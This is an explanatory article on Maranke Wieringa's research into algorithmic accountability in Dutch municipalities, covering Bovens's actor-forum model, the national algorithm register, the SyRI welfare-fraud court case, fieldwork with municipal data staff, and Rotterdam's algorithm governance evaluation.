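# Maranke Wieringa's research on algorithmic decision-making in Dutch municipalities

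## Accountability for algorithms in Dutch local government

Maranke Wieringa, a researcher affiliated with Utrecht University, studies how Dutch municipalities and other public bodies build, buy and oversee algorithms, and whether anyone can hold them to account for the results. An algorithm here is a set of rules that a computer follows to carry out a task. It may be a short list of conditions for sorting applications or a statistical model that scores residents by how likely they are to be committing fraud.

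Wieringa trained in cultural and media studies and began a PhD project at Utrecht in September 2018. *Welcoming our 2 new PhDs!*, an announcement by Data School, a Utrecht research group that works with public bodies on data projects, described the project's two parts. In the first, Wieringa would work with VNG Realisatie, an arm of the association of Dutch municipalities, to study how municipalities understood and practised accountability for algorithms. In the second, Wieringa would build a toolkit with municipal data staff to help them explain the choices behind an algorithm. Building it would also provide "a seat at the table", from which to observe the staff at work. In much of the later research, Wieringa likewise both helps officials and studies them.

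Five publications matter most. The first, a literature review, appeared in January 2020. *Paper vs. practice*, which Wieringa published with I. C. Fest and B. Wagner in 2022, draws on interviews about how legal and ethical rules influence public-sector data professionals. *Hey SyRI, tell me about algorithmic accountability* (Wieringa, 2023) relies mainly on documents to reconstruct the dispute over SyRI (System Risk Indication), a system that linked government data to flag people for possible welfare and tax fraud until a court struck down its legal basis. In July 2023, *Werken aan verantwoorde algoritmisering*, which Wieringa, Elschot and colleagues wrote for Rotterdam, evaluated the city's algorithm governance. *Municipalities Enacting Algorithms* (Wieringa, 2025) uses fieldnotes, interviews and documents from four years among municipalities to sort the municipalities into four types. Other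 researchers can retrace the literature review and most of the court case from published material, but for the fieldnotes they have to rely on Wieringa's account.

### Actor, forum, account

Wieringa uses a stricter definition of accountability than the everyday one, which can cover anything from good record-keeping to decency. The definition comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens finds the concept appealing but elusive and narrows it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which is a person or body. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

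An invented town pays benefits to 2,000 households and uses software to score each one for the chance of an error or fraud. Every month officials call in the fifty highest scorers. One woman has to hand over a year of bank statements, and the officials find nothing wrong. She complains to a member of the town council, who puts the matter on the agenda. The alderman for social affairs answers for the municipal executive, which is the actor, and the council is the forum. The alderman has to explain which data go into the score and what officials do with it. Bovens's definition also requires the alderman to justify the practice, for instance by showing that checking the highest scorers finds more errors than checking households at random, and that the gain is worth the intrusion. Council members can ask how many of last month's fifty had done nothing wrong. If they judge the practice unfair,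 they can refuse further money for the software or, in the extreme case, vote the alderman out.

The council is only one possible forum. A court would hear the mother's case if the town cut her benefit, and the data protection authority could investigate what the town did with her data. Each body would ask the town different questions about the same software.

Accountability can easily fail. The alderman cannot explain the formula if the supplier treats it as a trade secret, and the council will not ask about software it does not know exists. If the town only published the formula on its website, residents would have a description, but no forum would have questioned or judged anything, which is why Wieringa holds that transparency does not equal accountability. Council silence is a realistic worry, since Kersing, Oldenhof and colleagues (2025), in *Catching the bad apples to keep up the good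 work*, call political discussion of digital welfare in Dutch local government surprisingly limited. They warn that the lack of debate obscures decisions and hinders accountability.

Wieringa's first study, *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (2020), applied Bovens's scheme to existing scholarship. Wieringa searched two academic databases and collected 242 English-language articles from 2008 to 2018. The search included both "algorithmic accountability" and neighbouring terms such as the regulation of algorithms, so it covered law and computer science as well as governance studies. Grouping and ranking the articles by theme left 93 core ones. Wieringa read these for material on five points: the actor, the forum, the relationship between the two, the content and criteria of the account, and the consequences.

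The resulting definition describes algorithmic accountability as "a networked account for a socio-technical algorithmic system" across the stages of that system's life. More simply, it is an accountability relationship concerning an algorithmic system. In the invented town, the "socio-technical" system includes the official who reads the score as well as the code that computes it. The account is "networked" because no single person can give all of it. The supplier knows the formula, the data team knows what went in, the officials know how often they ignore the score, and the alderman knows why the town wanted it. The stages matter because answering a question about the purchase requires different people and documents than answering one about last month's checks.

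The review maps scholarly argument and cannot show what happens in a town hall. Its limits on language and date exclude the Dutch-language debate and everything after 2018. While the work was under way, Wieringa (2019) acknowledged in *Doing a systematic review/meta analysis on fuzzy phenomena* that the humanities seldom have the controlled experiments with comparable methods that such reviews usually draw on. So there was nothing to pool or average, and the definition rests on Wieringa's reading of the 93 articles.

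### What municipalities do with algorithms

The Netherlands has 342 municipalities. In 2015 central government made them responsible for youth care, much of the support for older and disabled people living at home, and a wider duty to help people with a limited capacity for work find jobs, without a matching increase in money and staff. Many municipalities came to see data analysis as the efficient way to allocate the resources they had.

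Welfare best shows why algorithms appeal to municipalities. Municipalities pay social assistance, the benefit of last resort, and must by law check that only people entitled to it receive it. In Gemeente Nissewaard's *De FG over gebruik algoritmen*, the data protection officer of that municipality, near Rotterdam, recalled that enforcement staff used to go through the files of all recipients every year, about 2,300 people including family members. A program that selects files for closer review saves much of this work and spares many recipients a yearly inspection, but it also determines who comes under suspicion.

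In 2021 the public broadcaster NOS and its regional partners identified at least 25 municipalities that classified residents by profile, according to NL Times' *At least 25 Dutch municipalities using algorithms to profile residents* (2021). Some wanted to detect welfare fraud, others to predict where organised crime might take hold or to reach people with debts in time. Nissewaard, Brielle, Deventer and Goirle had built risk profiles of social assistance recipients. Journalists had to search for these cases, so there may have been more.

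By then the childcare benefits scandal had made such profiling a national issue. The tax administration had used a risk-classification algorithm on applications for childcare benefit, and until 2018 the parents' nationality was one of its fraud indicators. In 2020 the data protection authority found this use of nationality discriminatory and unlawful.

Many municipal algorithms are more mundane than this, and officials may not think of them as algorithms at all. In *AI within municipalities* (2026), an interview about research by the Dutch bureau Dialogic, one of its researchers said that municipalities often use more algorithms than they initially think. People associate "AI" with ChatGPT or Copilot, and policy tends to focus on such tools too, although rule-based programs are equally important. Routine tools can also affect people's rights. Gemeente.nu, a local government news site, reports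 in *Meer dan helft gemeenten gebruikt gezichtsscans bij vaststellen identiteit* (2026) that more than half of municipalities now compare faces automatically when they establish a resident's identity. The cabinet wants to give the practice a legal basis, but it has no overview of which municipalities comply with the privacy rules.

A good part of this software comes from suppliers. *Stacking Up* (2025), a graduation thesis at Delft University of Technology, reports that municipal reliance on software as a service (programs that a supplier runs and a customer rents) for main tasks rose from 16% in 2017 to 70% in 2025. A small municipality has largely the same legal duties as Amsterdam but a fraction of the staff, and often no employee with experience in data work. Because all 342 municipalities carry out the same national laws, a supplier can also sell much the same package to many of them.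 Relying on suppliers makes accountability harder, because the alderman who owes the council an explanation may first have to ask a company for it.

### The national algorithm register

An algorithm register is a list in which a public body describes the algorithms it uses. Some registers are internal, and Rotterdam has its own, but the national Algorithm Register is open to everyone. The government launched it in early 2022, partly because of a parliamentary motion by Jesse Klaver. State secretary E. van Marum recounted this history in a September 2025 letter from the interior ministry to parliament, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). The national register's main purpose is transparency towards citizens, but public bodies, supervisors and academics also increasingly use it.

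Each entry in the Algorithm Register has a description in ordinary language, a publication category, any impact assessments the organisation has carried out, a status such as "in use", and the date of the last change. For example, the national health inspectorate describes a decision tree that helps it choose which new care providers to look at first. This entry is in the category "impactful algorithms" and lists a data protection impact assessment. On the register's *Municipality of Rotterdam* page, the city describes the automatic measurement of groundwater levels. That entry is in the category "other algorithms", and the city left the field for impact assessments empty.

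On 5 June 2026 the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations. Only 41 descriptions concerned high-risk AI systems, 653 concerned impactful algorithms, and slightly more than half concerned neither. Of the 342 municipalities, 195 had published something, 89 had joined without publishing, and 58 had not joined. Amsterdam had 69 entries, Utrecht 45 and The Hague 43, while most other participating municipalities had only a handful.

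These numbers measure willingness to publish, not how many algorithms a municipality runs. Deventer and Goirle, two of the municipalities that the broadcasters named in 2021 for profiling benefit recipients, had joined the register by June 2026 but had published nothing in it. They may have stopped profiling years ago, but a resident cannot tell from the register.

An entry also does not guarantee much of an explanation. The Auditdienst Rijk, central government's internal auditor, examined 37 entries by ten national bodies, and Gemeente.nu published the results in *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (October 2026). The bodies nearly always filled in the administrative fields correctly, but they listed almost only advantages in the field for the considerations behind an algorithm. Two thirds left the field for impact assessments empty, and an outsider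 could not follow a third of the entries. Half of the ten bodies had no procedure for registering algorithms they had bought, and it was not always clear whether the developer or the user should register them. None of the ten was a municipality, so the percentages do not apply to municipalities, but municipalities very probably have the same problem with bought software, given how much of it they rent.

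Registration is voluntary. Gemeente Beuningen's *AI- en Algoritmebeleid 2025* (2025), published in July 2025, noted that participation was not yet compulsory and that the municipality had entered three algorithms voluntarily. Two months later the ministry wrote to parliament that a legal duty was "(not yet)" opportune. Officials who explored the option had concluded that a duty would slow things down and take a lot of time and money. No later law appears to have changed this, and as of December 2026 municipalities still decide for themselves whether to publish.

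Instead of a duty, the state secretary relied on a standard that an outside auditor could check. The government would turn its Algorithm Framework, a guide to the rules and good practice for public algorithms, into auditable norms. A municipal executive would then answer to its council on the basis of the auditor's statement, and national supervisors would build on that. In Bovens's terms this is a sound design, because it gives the council something definite to question, but the framework itself is a weakness. In a second investigation, which Gemeente.nu also covered, the auditors found that the framework had been largely unknown beforehand at six of eight national bodies, and that staff who build and manage algorithms thought it too complex. Only three of the eight could largely show that their algorithm complied with the EU's data protection law. A municipality with one privacy officer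 is unlikely to find this easier than large national bodies do.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, oversees municipalities. Since January 2023 it has coordinated the supervision of algorithms and AI that put fundamental rights at risk, and it has a separate directorate for this. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will legally require public bodies to assess how certain high-risk AI systems could affect people's fundamental rights before using them, record how they will limit the risks, and report to the supervisor, according to Gemeente.nu's *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan* (2026). The authority advises organisations to start practising now and offers a national pilot where they can do so. The requirement covers only high-risk AI, so it will mostly not apply to the simple rule-based programs that municipalities tend to overlook.

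## What the SyRI court case showed about accountability

The Dutch state described SyRI as "a simple decision tree" that compared records the government already held. Opponents of SyRI thought it undermined the presumption of innocence. In the 2023 article on the dispute, Wieringa asked to what extent existing ways of holding government to account work for algorithms, which new questions algorithms raise, and what can close the gaps in accountability.

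The ministry kept SyRI's model secret, so Wieringa could not study the system directly. Wieringa instead used what ethnographers call scavenging, which means collecting the traces that a closed organisation leaves elsewhere. These included government files that campaigners had obtained, parliamentary questions, official advice, newspaper articles and talks by people involved. Wieringa also attended the court hearing in October 2019. Wieringa used this material to build a timeline and analysed each episode in Bovens's terms, asking who had to explain what to whom and what consequences could follow.

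### How SyRI selected people

To use SyRI, a municipality had to form an alliance with at least one other public body, such as the tax administration, the immigration service or the agency that pays unemployment benefits. The alliance then applied to the minister of social affairs. The Hague District Court described the procedure in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). The application had to state the project's aim, the data each partner would supply, and the indicators and risk model the alliance wanted to use. Each partner judged for itself whether its data were necessary. A national steering group advised the minister, who announced the start of the project in the Government Gazette.

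The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, education, debts, benefits, civic integration and whether someone had health insurance. A single project did not have to use them all, but the court found it hard to imagine any personal data that did not qualify.

The selection had two phases. In the first, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes. It then ran the result through the risk model. Each indicator that applied to a person added points, with less likely indicators adding more. Anyone who reached a fixed threshold became a potential hit. One of the state's examples was a person who received social assistance as a single householder but a healthcare allowance for married couples.

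The first phase ended when the foundation restored the identities of the hits and sent their data to the minister. In the second, analysts at the Social Affairs and Employment Inspectorate decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister then sent the alliance a risk report on each person selected. A municipality could open an investigation based on a report, but could not impose a sanction based on the report alone. The report could stay in a register for two years, and nobody had to tell the person about it. Residents could ask whether the register contained a report on them, but they first had to know that the project existed.

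Wieringa counts five SyRI projects in four municipalities, all in what the state called "problem neighbourhoods". The projects achieved little. In Eindhoven the project team had to work around SyRI for half of its investigation, partly because of poor data, and did not use it at all for the other half. In Capelle aan den IJssel SyRI found nothing that other methods had not already found, and nobody followed up its leads.

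Rotterdam withdrew from two SyRI projects. In 2016 it dropped one on address fraud after a month because it lacked the staff. The second, in the neighbourhoods of Bloemhof and Hillesluis, began in 2018. The city council debated it on and off from March 2019, and residents and a trade union protested in June. Mayor Ahmed Aboutaleb ended it in July because "it went too far", according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). Haarlem had stopped its project a little earlier, citing lack of time.

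### The judgment of February 2020

The Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists sued the state in March 2018, together with three other interest groups, a national council of benefit clients and two writers, Maxim Februari and Tommy Wieringa. The trade union federation FNV joined them. The court declared the client council's claims inadmissible because it had no legal personality, and the writers' claims inadmissible because they could not show that SyRI had any concrete connection with their lives.

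Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A government may interfere with these only if the law provides for it and the interference is "necessary in a democratic society" for a purpose such as the country's economic wellbeing. Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life, so they argued mainly about whether the state could justify it.

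The court sided with the state on SyRI's purpose. It accepted that welfare fraud was costly and that the government should use new technology against it. The claimants pointed to the projects' poor results, but the court held that the state did not have to prove in advance that SyRI was effective.

The law failed because it did not strike a fair balance between that purpose and people's privacy. It did not say which facts could point to fraud, how the model worked or how the inspectorate had validated it. The state withheld this from the judges too, arguing that people would adjust their behaviour if they knew. The court therefore could not check whether SyRI really was a simple decision tree, and did not see how people could defend themselves against a risk report. It also saw a danger that SyRI would make links based on bias, such as bias against people with an immigration background, and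 could not tell whether the state had dealt with it.

The judges also objected that each partner assessed only its own files and that no independent body examined beforehand whether combining all of them was necessary. The steering group could not provide this review, because its advice was not binding and its members had an interest in fighting fraud.

The court ruled for the coalition and declared the provisions on SyRI non-binding, but it left the general power to exchange data intact. The coalition did not learn what was in the model, because the court refused to order the state to disclose the models used in Eindhoven and Capelle. The court reasoned that the claimants could seek them through a separate administrative procedure.

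The government did not appeal. In a letter published on Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's publications site, the state secretary wrote that this was partly because SyRI had not proved itself as an instrument. The government soon proposed a broader data-sharing law, which critics called "Super SyRI". In *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021) considered it arguably more invasive than the law the court had rejected.

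### What the forums asked and what they learned

Long before the lawsuit, the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on legislation, had examined the plans. They could ask whether SyRI was proportionate and whether a less intrusive method would be enough. The authority found that the government had compared unequal situations in its explanatory note, and so had not shown that SyRI was the least intrusive option. Both bodies advised against the proposals but could not block them. The government made some changes but left the question of proportionality largely open. The authority's earlier criticism had also helped bring SyRI about, because it had objected that a predecessor called Black Box lacked a legal basis, which the new law then supplied.

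Parliament could have rejected that law, but both chambers passed it without debate in the autumn of 2013 as a "hammer piece", a bill on which the chair simply brings down the gavel. Wieringa suggests that politicians saw SyRI as an uncontroversial administrative tool. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* recounts that several of them later had trouble remembering being involved.

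The coalition of campaigners had no formal power over the state. It began with an information request under the predecessor of today's Open Government Act. The request covered 113 documents. The ministry released 12 in full and 52 in part, and withheld the other 49, of which 25 were off-topic or already public. The coalition did not get the audit reports and privacy impact assessments it needed to judge whether SyRI was proportionate, and it went to court.

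The court could impose the heaviest consequence and did so, but it asked narrower questions than the coalition. It could test the legislation against the Convention, but held that it was not its task to decide what value society should attach to the interests at stake.

The coalition turned to the press for the wider debate. According to Wieringa, it brought in the two writers partly because they could appear on prime-time television, so it lost little when the court turned them away. Journalists knew hardly more about the model than the coalition did, and mostly asked why the government wanted SyRI and where it was being used. They could embarrass the government but not force it to answer. In June 2019, for example, *de Volkskrant* reported that SyRI had not uncovered a single case of fraud.

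The lawsuit and the publicity renewed politicians' interest in SyRI. In June 2018 two MPs proposed that the government disclose SyRI's data files, algorithms and methods of analysis, but the state secretary refused. One of the MPs, Buitenweg, asked repeatedly about the Capelle project and found the answers incomplete and evasive. After the judgment, in a reply published on Officiële bekendmakingen, the state secretary acknowledged that the draft and final versions of a project report gave different numbers of investigations prompted by SyRI. The ministry could no longer trace the reason for the change. As far as the state secretary could establish, no investigations had followed SyRI's risk reports in Capelle.

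### Two gaps and a remedy

Wieringa identifies two accountability gaps. The first is that parliament failed to examine SyRI before it came into use, despite warnings. The second is that the court struck down the law for different reasons than the coalition had for opposing SyRI. The coalition wanted to know whether the Netherlands should have such a system at all, and nobody answered that question in court.

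Neither gap is unique to algorithms, since parliaments pass other bills without debate and judges leave other policy choices to politicians. Wieringa concedes that the problem is partly old but argues that algorithms amplify it. Politicians who think of a system as a mere tool may not notice that it involves political choices. A system can also work differently in different places and change over time, so an expert witness may be unable to answer every question about it.

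The article also separates three kinds of questions that a forum can ask about an algorithm. The first kind concerns the decisions around it, namely why the government wants the system and which public values it has weighed. The second concerns how the system works and how it has been tested, and the third concerns where and on whom officials use it. In court, the coalition mainly asked questions of the first kind. The state replied that the technology was simple, which may have been true but did not answer the coalition's question.

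Wieringa mainly recommends that elected politicians ask all three kinds of questions before a system goes into use, because the other forums find it very hard to repair the damage later. Wieringa also values having several forums with overlapping demands, though some scholars regard this as a disorder. In the SyRI case, the coalition could use the court's power and the press's reach to make up for its own weakness. But campaigners should expect each forum to want a different kind of account.

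The article's most useful part is its distinction between the three kinds of questions. The claim that algorithms amplify the problem is less well supported, because Wieringa does not compare SyRI with a fraud measure that used no algorithm. Inspectors with a paper checklist would also have reason to keep it secret. Appelman and colleagues support the broader concern from a legal perspective. They regard transparency as largely a precondition for addressing the real question, whether it is justified to put people under suspicion in this way, and warn that arguments about technology can draw attention away from it.

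### How far one case reaches

The documents establish that parliament held no debate, that the authority objected and that the court struck down the law, but they are weaker evidence of motives. Wieringa writes that politicians admitted they had been inattentive, but the footnotes for this cite a single newspaper article from October 2019. Wieringa reports only that people informally cited media and public pressure among the reasons for Rotterdam's withdrawal. The project's timing fits that explanation, but SyRI's poor record elsewhere could also have played a part. The case also cannot show that a debate in 2013 would have changed the law, since a majority might have heard the objections and voted for it anyway.

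SyRI is also an unusual case because it became famous through a lawsuit brought by a well-organised coalition. A study of it cannot show how often a council asks about a system without publicity and gets a proper answer.

The court's reasoning applies only partly to municipalities. The court did not forbid all risk profiling. It distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which judges had accepted the exchange of a limited set of data and risk profiles based on objective criteria. A municipality that checks a few of its own files could argue that its practice is closer to those cases, but it would still have to show what its criteria are and why they are sound.

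The political lesson may matter more locally than it did nationally. SyRI needed an act of parliament, which gave politicians an obvious chance to object, even if they missed it. A municipality can often start using a program under its existing powers, or rent one from a supplier, without a vote, so the council has to find out about the program some other way before it can ask Wieringa's questions. The reason for the secrecy can also differ. The state had SyRI's model and chose not to show it to the judges, whereas a municipality that rents its software may never have seen the model.

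## What interviews and fieldwork found inside municipalities

While the SyRI case was before the court, Wieringa was visiting municipal staff who worked with data. Much of what they said first appeared in *Paper vs. practice* (Fest, Wieringa and Wagner, 2022), an article written with Isabelle Fest, who did the same kind of research at the national police, and Ben Wagner, who devised the framework for comparing the two. The article examines how legal and ethical frameworks, ranging from EU data protection law to voluntary principles that cities had written for themselves, influence the daily work of "data professionals". It uses this broad term for both the people who build models and the civil servants who write policy for them, because many staff did not identify with a single job title.

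### Who took part

The article draws on 24 interviews, but 21 of them were with police staff. The other three, which lasted about 45 minutes each, were with a municipality's data protection officer, a municipal adviser on digital ethics and a policy adviser at the association of municipalities. Most of the municipal evidence therefore comes from 94 field notes that Wieringa made on 25 municipalities between November 2018 and June 2021.

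Some visits lasted a day or more. More often Wieringa sat in on meetings between municipalities, talked to civil servants about their organisation, or gave a presentation at a data awareness event and observed the people there. Some of the 25 municipalities had invested heavily in data work, while others had barely begun.

The police were chosen as a contrast because they build most of their own algorithms and have much more technical knowledge in house, whereas municipalities tend to buy theirs. If both struggled with the same problems, a shortage of technical staff was probably not the main cause.

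The three researchers coded the transcripts and notes in several rounds, looking for patterns and then for sentences that supported them. For the final comparison they sorted the material under ten headings, such as lawful basis, harm and accuracy, drawn from British government guidance, a literature review and EU guidelines. This was harder than they expected because the headings overlapped and they interpreted them differently, and they rewrote their findings several times. They came to sympathise with officials who have to apply such a framework between other tasks.

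### What staff did with the rules

Most data professionals knew that rules existed and were glad to have them. They knew data protection law best. The municipal data protection officer said that processing data without a lawful basis was illegitimate, "Full stop! Period!" But in municipalities, usually only a few people, such as privacy and security officers, knew the frameworks in detail, and most data professionals did not use frameworks regularly.

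They complained that the frameworks were too abstract. At a meeting about a new human rights impact assessment for algorithms, one participant described a lawyer who insists on a principle and a data scientist who replies, "so do I need to go left or right?" Similarly, an analyst in the invented town with the benefits software would know that the law forbids discrimination, but not whether that means removing postcodes from the score. Keeping them could single out neighbourhoods where many people with an immigration background live, but the score could be less accurate without them.

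Municipalities tried to close the gap with practical tools. Some used the Data Ethics Decision Aid (DEDA), a discussion tool from Utrecht Data School, or the IAMA, the Dutch human rights impact assessment for algorithms. In some, staff also asked first what they wanted to do, then what the law allowed, and then what was feasible. One police data professional described almost the reverse, experimenting first and going to the lawyers only if the result looked useful.

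The association of municipalities offered a questionnaire for assessing privacy risks. The data protection officer thought it was great in principle but decided "I won't use it", because after an hour the officer was worn out and nowhere near the end.

Fest and colleagues nevertheless argue that the frameworks have an effect, because staff absorb parts of them and apply those parts without referring to the frameworks. They describe a data team in a small municipality that was asked for a dashboard about one disadvantaged neighbourhood. The team built one for the whole municipality instead, because it feared that figures for a single neighbourhood would lack context and that councillors might misuse them for political reasons.

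The team was evidently thinking about misuse, but the article mentions no framework behind its decision. The team might have learned its caution at university or from newspapers rather than from a framework, and the study could not separate these influences. The claim that frameworks work implicitly is therefore plausible but hard to test.

The dashboard also illustrates a problem for accountability, because the municipality's own staff decided how to present the figures to councillors. They may have decided well, but a council cannot question a choice it does not know about. Siffels, van den Berg and colleagues (2022) warn of the same problem in *Public Values and Technological Change*, their study of how municipalities deal with data ethics. Civil servants who do not recognise a choice as ethical or political can end up making decisions beyond their mandate. The two studies are not fully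 independent, since Utrecht University lists an earlier paper that Wieringa wrote with M. T. Schaefer, a co-author of the 2022 study.

Staff also had wide discretion over accuracy. Software that predicts fraud always makes some mistakes, so someone has to decide how many are acceptable. If the invented town called in a hundred households a month instead of fifty, it would probably find more errors but also bother more people who had done nothing wrong. Data professionals in one municipality joked about the "Lisa standard", named after their supervisor (the article uses a pseudonym). A choice was good enough if Lisa understood it and agreed. A police data professional said that data scientists "just kind of make up" acceptable levels of accuracy. Two remarks are not enough evidence to tell how most public bodies set these levels, but a council could reasonably ask who chose the cut-off and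 on what grounds.

### Why the authors want general literacy

Managers, policy advisers and the officials who use a system usually knew far less about it than the data staff. They could not question technical choices, so the data staff made these largely on their own. Difficult legal and ethical questions often went to a data protection officer or a lawyer, because the others did not feel able to answer them. VNG Realisatie (2022) likewise reported that, outside the teams that develop and manage algorithms, municipalities did not always have oversight of them.

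Fest and colleagues conclude that many more people in a public body need to understand data and the legal and ethical questions it raises. Hiring another specialist would give the data team someone else to ask, but the manager who approves the system would still be unable to judge the answers. In the invented town, it would be enough for the head of the benefits department to know that the score is based on old case files, and that officials who always follow it have in effect let the software decide. The department head would not need to write code.

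The authors also want staff to return to these questions during a project, because teams tended to settle every dilemma at the start and avoid it afterwards. They see no use in yet another set of principles.

Some of the missing knowledge is basic. One municipal data professional thought that colleagues who heard about their taking part in research on algorithms would protest that the municipality did not use any. People with less technical knowledge often used the word "algorithm" only for complex systems such as neural networks, so they could overlook the risks of a simple administrative program. Dialogic still found the same problem in 2026.

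The police comparison supports the argument up to a point. The police had more technical expertise, but it was also concentrated in particular groups, and one data professional spoke of a language barrier with the colleagues who wanted a problem solved. However, the two sets of evidence differ, because Fest mostly interviewed technical staff, while Wieringa took notes on a mixed group. The authors found, for example, that privacy officers seemed to play a larger role in municipalities, but this may partly be because Wieringa attended the kind of meetings they go to.

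The study gives stronger evidence that knowledge is lacking than that training would help, since the researchers did not test whether training changes anyone's decisions. Time may be as scarce as knowledge. A data manager in a small municipality pointed out that Amsterdam had an entire data science department, while "we have to do it on top of what we're already doing". The researchers ask for extra capacity as well as literacy, but for the smallest municipalities, sharing a specialist might help sooner than a course for everyone.

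Most of the municipal fieldwork for the article is more than five years old, but Utrecht still has a gap between rules and practice. According to Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025), the city has a policy on algorithms, but staff do not apply the internal guidelines consistently.

### The human rights interviews of 2021

*Hoe gemeenten besluiten over algoritmen & mensenrechten* (Choi, van Eck and Hukshorn, 2021), a study for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, draws on interviews with staff of eleven municipalities and one partnership of five others. The interviewees described a more orderly process in the same period, with fixed procedures for buying or introducing an algorithm. A few municipalities explicitly asked whether the algorithm would affect human rights, but more often the question came up implicitly, much as Fest and colleagues found.

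The difference probably comes from whom the researchers reached. Choi and colleagues looked for municipalities with several years' experience of innovation and excluded those that said they used no algorithms. The institute also approached them through a formal invitation to the municipal executive, whereas Wieringa heard some things by the coffee machine. A municipality can have a fixed procedure that its data staff rarely think about.

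Choi and colleagues report that all the municipalities regarded the decision to build or buy a system as the most important moment for considering human rights. They had no special arrangements to protect residents once a system was running, and relied on the ordinary procedures for objections and complaints. A series of objections may reveal a fault in the software, but if a separate department handles them, the people who could repair it may never find out.

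### The same software in different hands

Wieringa's 2025 chapter, *Municipalities Enacting Algorithms*, starts from the idea that an algorithm is something an organisation does. Wieringa uses the term "enactment" for the way an organisation puts an algorithm into practice. Two organisations can enact similar or even technically identical systems differently, which can completely change the legal, ethical and social implications.

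Suppose a neighbouring town rents the same software as the invented town. The first town calls in the fifty highest-scoring households and demands a year of bank statements. The second sends someone to help its fifty highest-scoring households correct their forms before a small mistake grows into a debt. The code and the scores could be identical, but a household whose forms are correct would lose some privacy in the first town and only receive an unneeded offer of help in the second. A council that asked only how the software calculates the score would not learn of this difference.

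Scan cars are a milder real-life example, though not one of Wieringa's. According to the Algorithm Register's *Scan car* entry, Nijmegen photographs parked vehicles to check whether drivers have paid or have a permit. A second entry, *tax enforcement parking enforcement*, describes similar checks but adds that the car collects data on parking demand and types of permit holder. Using scan cars for planning as well as enforcement raises an additional privacy question.

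Choi and colleagues only appear to contradict this idea when they argue that common software makes municipalities more alike. They reason that the supplier interprets the national rules and every customer then works with that interpretation. They also found it hard to establish how much local policy a municipality could add. A supplier can fix the formula and the data fields for hundreds of customers at once, but each municipality still decides whom to call in and whether an official may ignore the score. The supplier can therefore explain the formula but cannot account for what each municipality does with the result.

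### Four types of municipality

Wieringa bases the chapter on four years among Dutch municipalities. As in the SyRI study, Wieringa "scavenged" the material, which this time included field notes and interviews as well as documents. The 2022 article probably uses some of the same material, since the periods seem to overlap, so the two publications should not count as entirely separate evidence.

Wieringa derives four archetypes from this material, which she calls frontrunners, fast fashionistas, conscientious cat-observers and slowpokes. They enact algorithms in different ways and with different goals. The third name appears to come from a Dutch expression, "looking the cat out of the tree", which means waiting to see what happens before acting. The archetypes are simplified patterns, and a municipality might resemble one in its parking department and another in its benefits department.

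Wieringa sees benefits and drawbacks in all four types and considers recommendations "highly situational", so the names are not a ranking from best to worst. Rotterdam has called itself a frontrunner, but a city's description of itself does not determine its type.

Wieringa cautiously recommends the strategy of the conscientious cat-observer to municipalities that are only beginning to deal with algorithms, as "potentially more compatible" with the responsible and accountable use that the public and politicians currently demand. The advice is based on those demands and could change if they did. Wieringa does not claim that careful observers make fewer mistakes or save more money.

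The earlier fieldwork suggests why waiting could suit a beginner. A municipality with few knowledgeable staff would struggle to question a supplier, and after the recent scandals many municipalities saw algorithms as a volatile subject. But municipalities also face pressure to move quickly. In Universiteit Leiden's *Municipalities too eager to digitalise, professor warns* (2025), Jiska Engelbert describes them racing to introduce virtual services and fraud detection, and calls for civil servants who dare to push back.

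A municipality learns from waiting only if others go first and are open about what went wrong. The national register is not much help if municipal entries resemble those of the national bodies that the government's auditors examined, which listed almost only advantages. A municipality may also think it is waiting when it already uses algorithms. The municipalities that told Choi and colleagues they used none had forgotten about those in their software packages. A municipality that wants to wait would first have to find out what it already uses.

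### Access and selection

Wieringa gained this access partly by working with municipalities. The PhD project involved the association of municipalities, and civil servants invited Wieringa to speak at their events. People who know a researcher may admit things they would leave out of a questionnaire, such as refusing to use an official tool. But municipalities that organise a data awareness event probably care more about the subject than most. Staff who have just heard Wieringa speak may also talk more about accountability than they usually would.

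Other researchers cannot easily check the 2022 article's interpretation, because the confidentiality agreements that made access possible mean the transcripts and field notes are not public. Wieringa did all the municipal fieldwork for the article, and someone else with the same notes might have stressed different problems. The typology also depends on a researcher's judgement about which differences between municipalities matter most.

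The 25 municipalities in the article made up about 7% of the 352 that existed then. Wieringa deliberately included very different ones, which is a sensible way to discover the range of practices but cannot show how common each one is. Nor can it show how many of today's 342 municipalities belong to each of the four types, such as slowpokes or fast fashionistas. To find out, a researcher would have to put the same questions to all of them, including those that believe they have no algorithms.

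## Evaluations and audits: Rotterdam in 2023 and other cities since

Rotterdam has tried to find out which algorithms its departments use and whether anyone controls them. After the city's audit office investigated one of these algorithms and made many recommendations, the consultancy Berenschot designed a set of roles and checks, which Rotterdam calls its algorithm governance. The city introduced the design almost unchanged at the start of 2022. Eighteen months later, Wieringa and colleagues evaluated how well it worked.

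All four authors worked for Rotterdam. Wieringa was one of two external algorithm experts the city hired in early 2023 to maintain its register, assess risks and advise departments. Eef Elschot, the adviser on data and ethics, was responsible for guiding IAMAs and DEDAs. Tara Cohen and Leonie Peters did data work in the department for work and income.

The governance follows the three-lines model. The first line is the department that uses an algorithm, where a process owner is responsible for the work the algorithm supports. The algorithm experts and the ethics adviser form the second line, and independent audit is the third. Wieringa and Elschot were therefore evaluating a system they helped to run. They acknowledge in the report that the second line should not evaluate itself, but the city had no suitable third line to do the evaluation.

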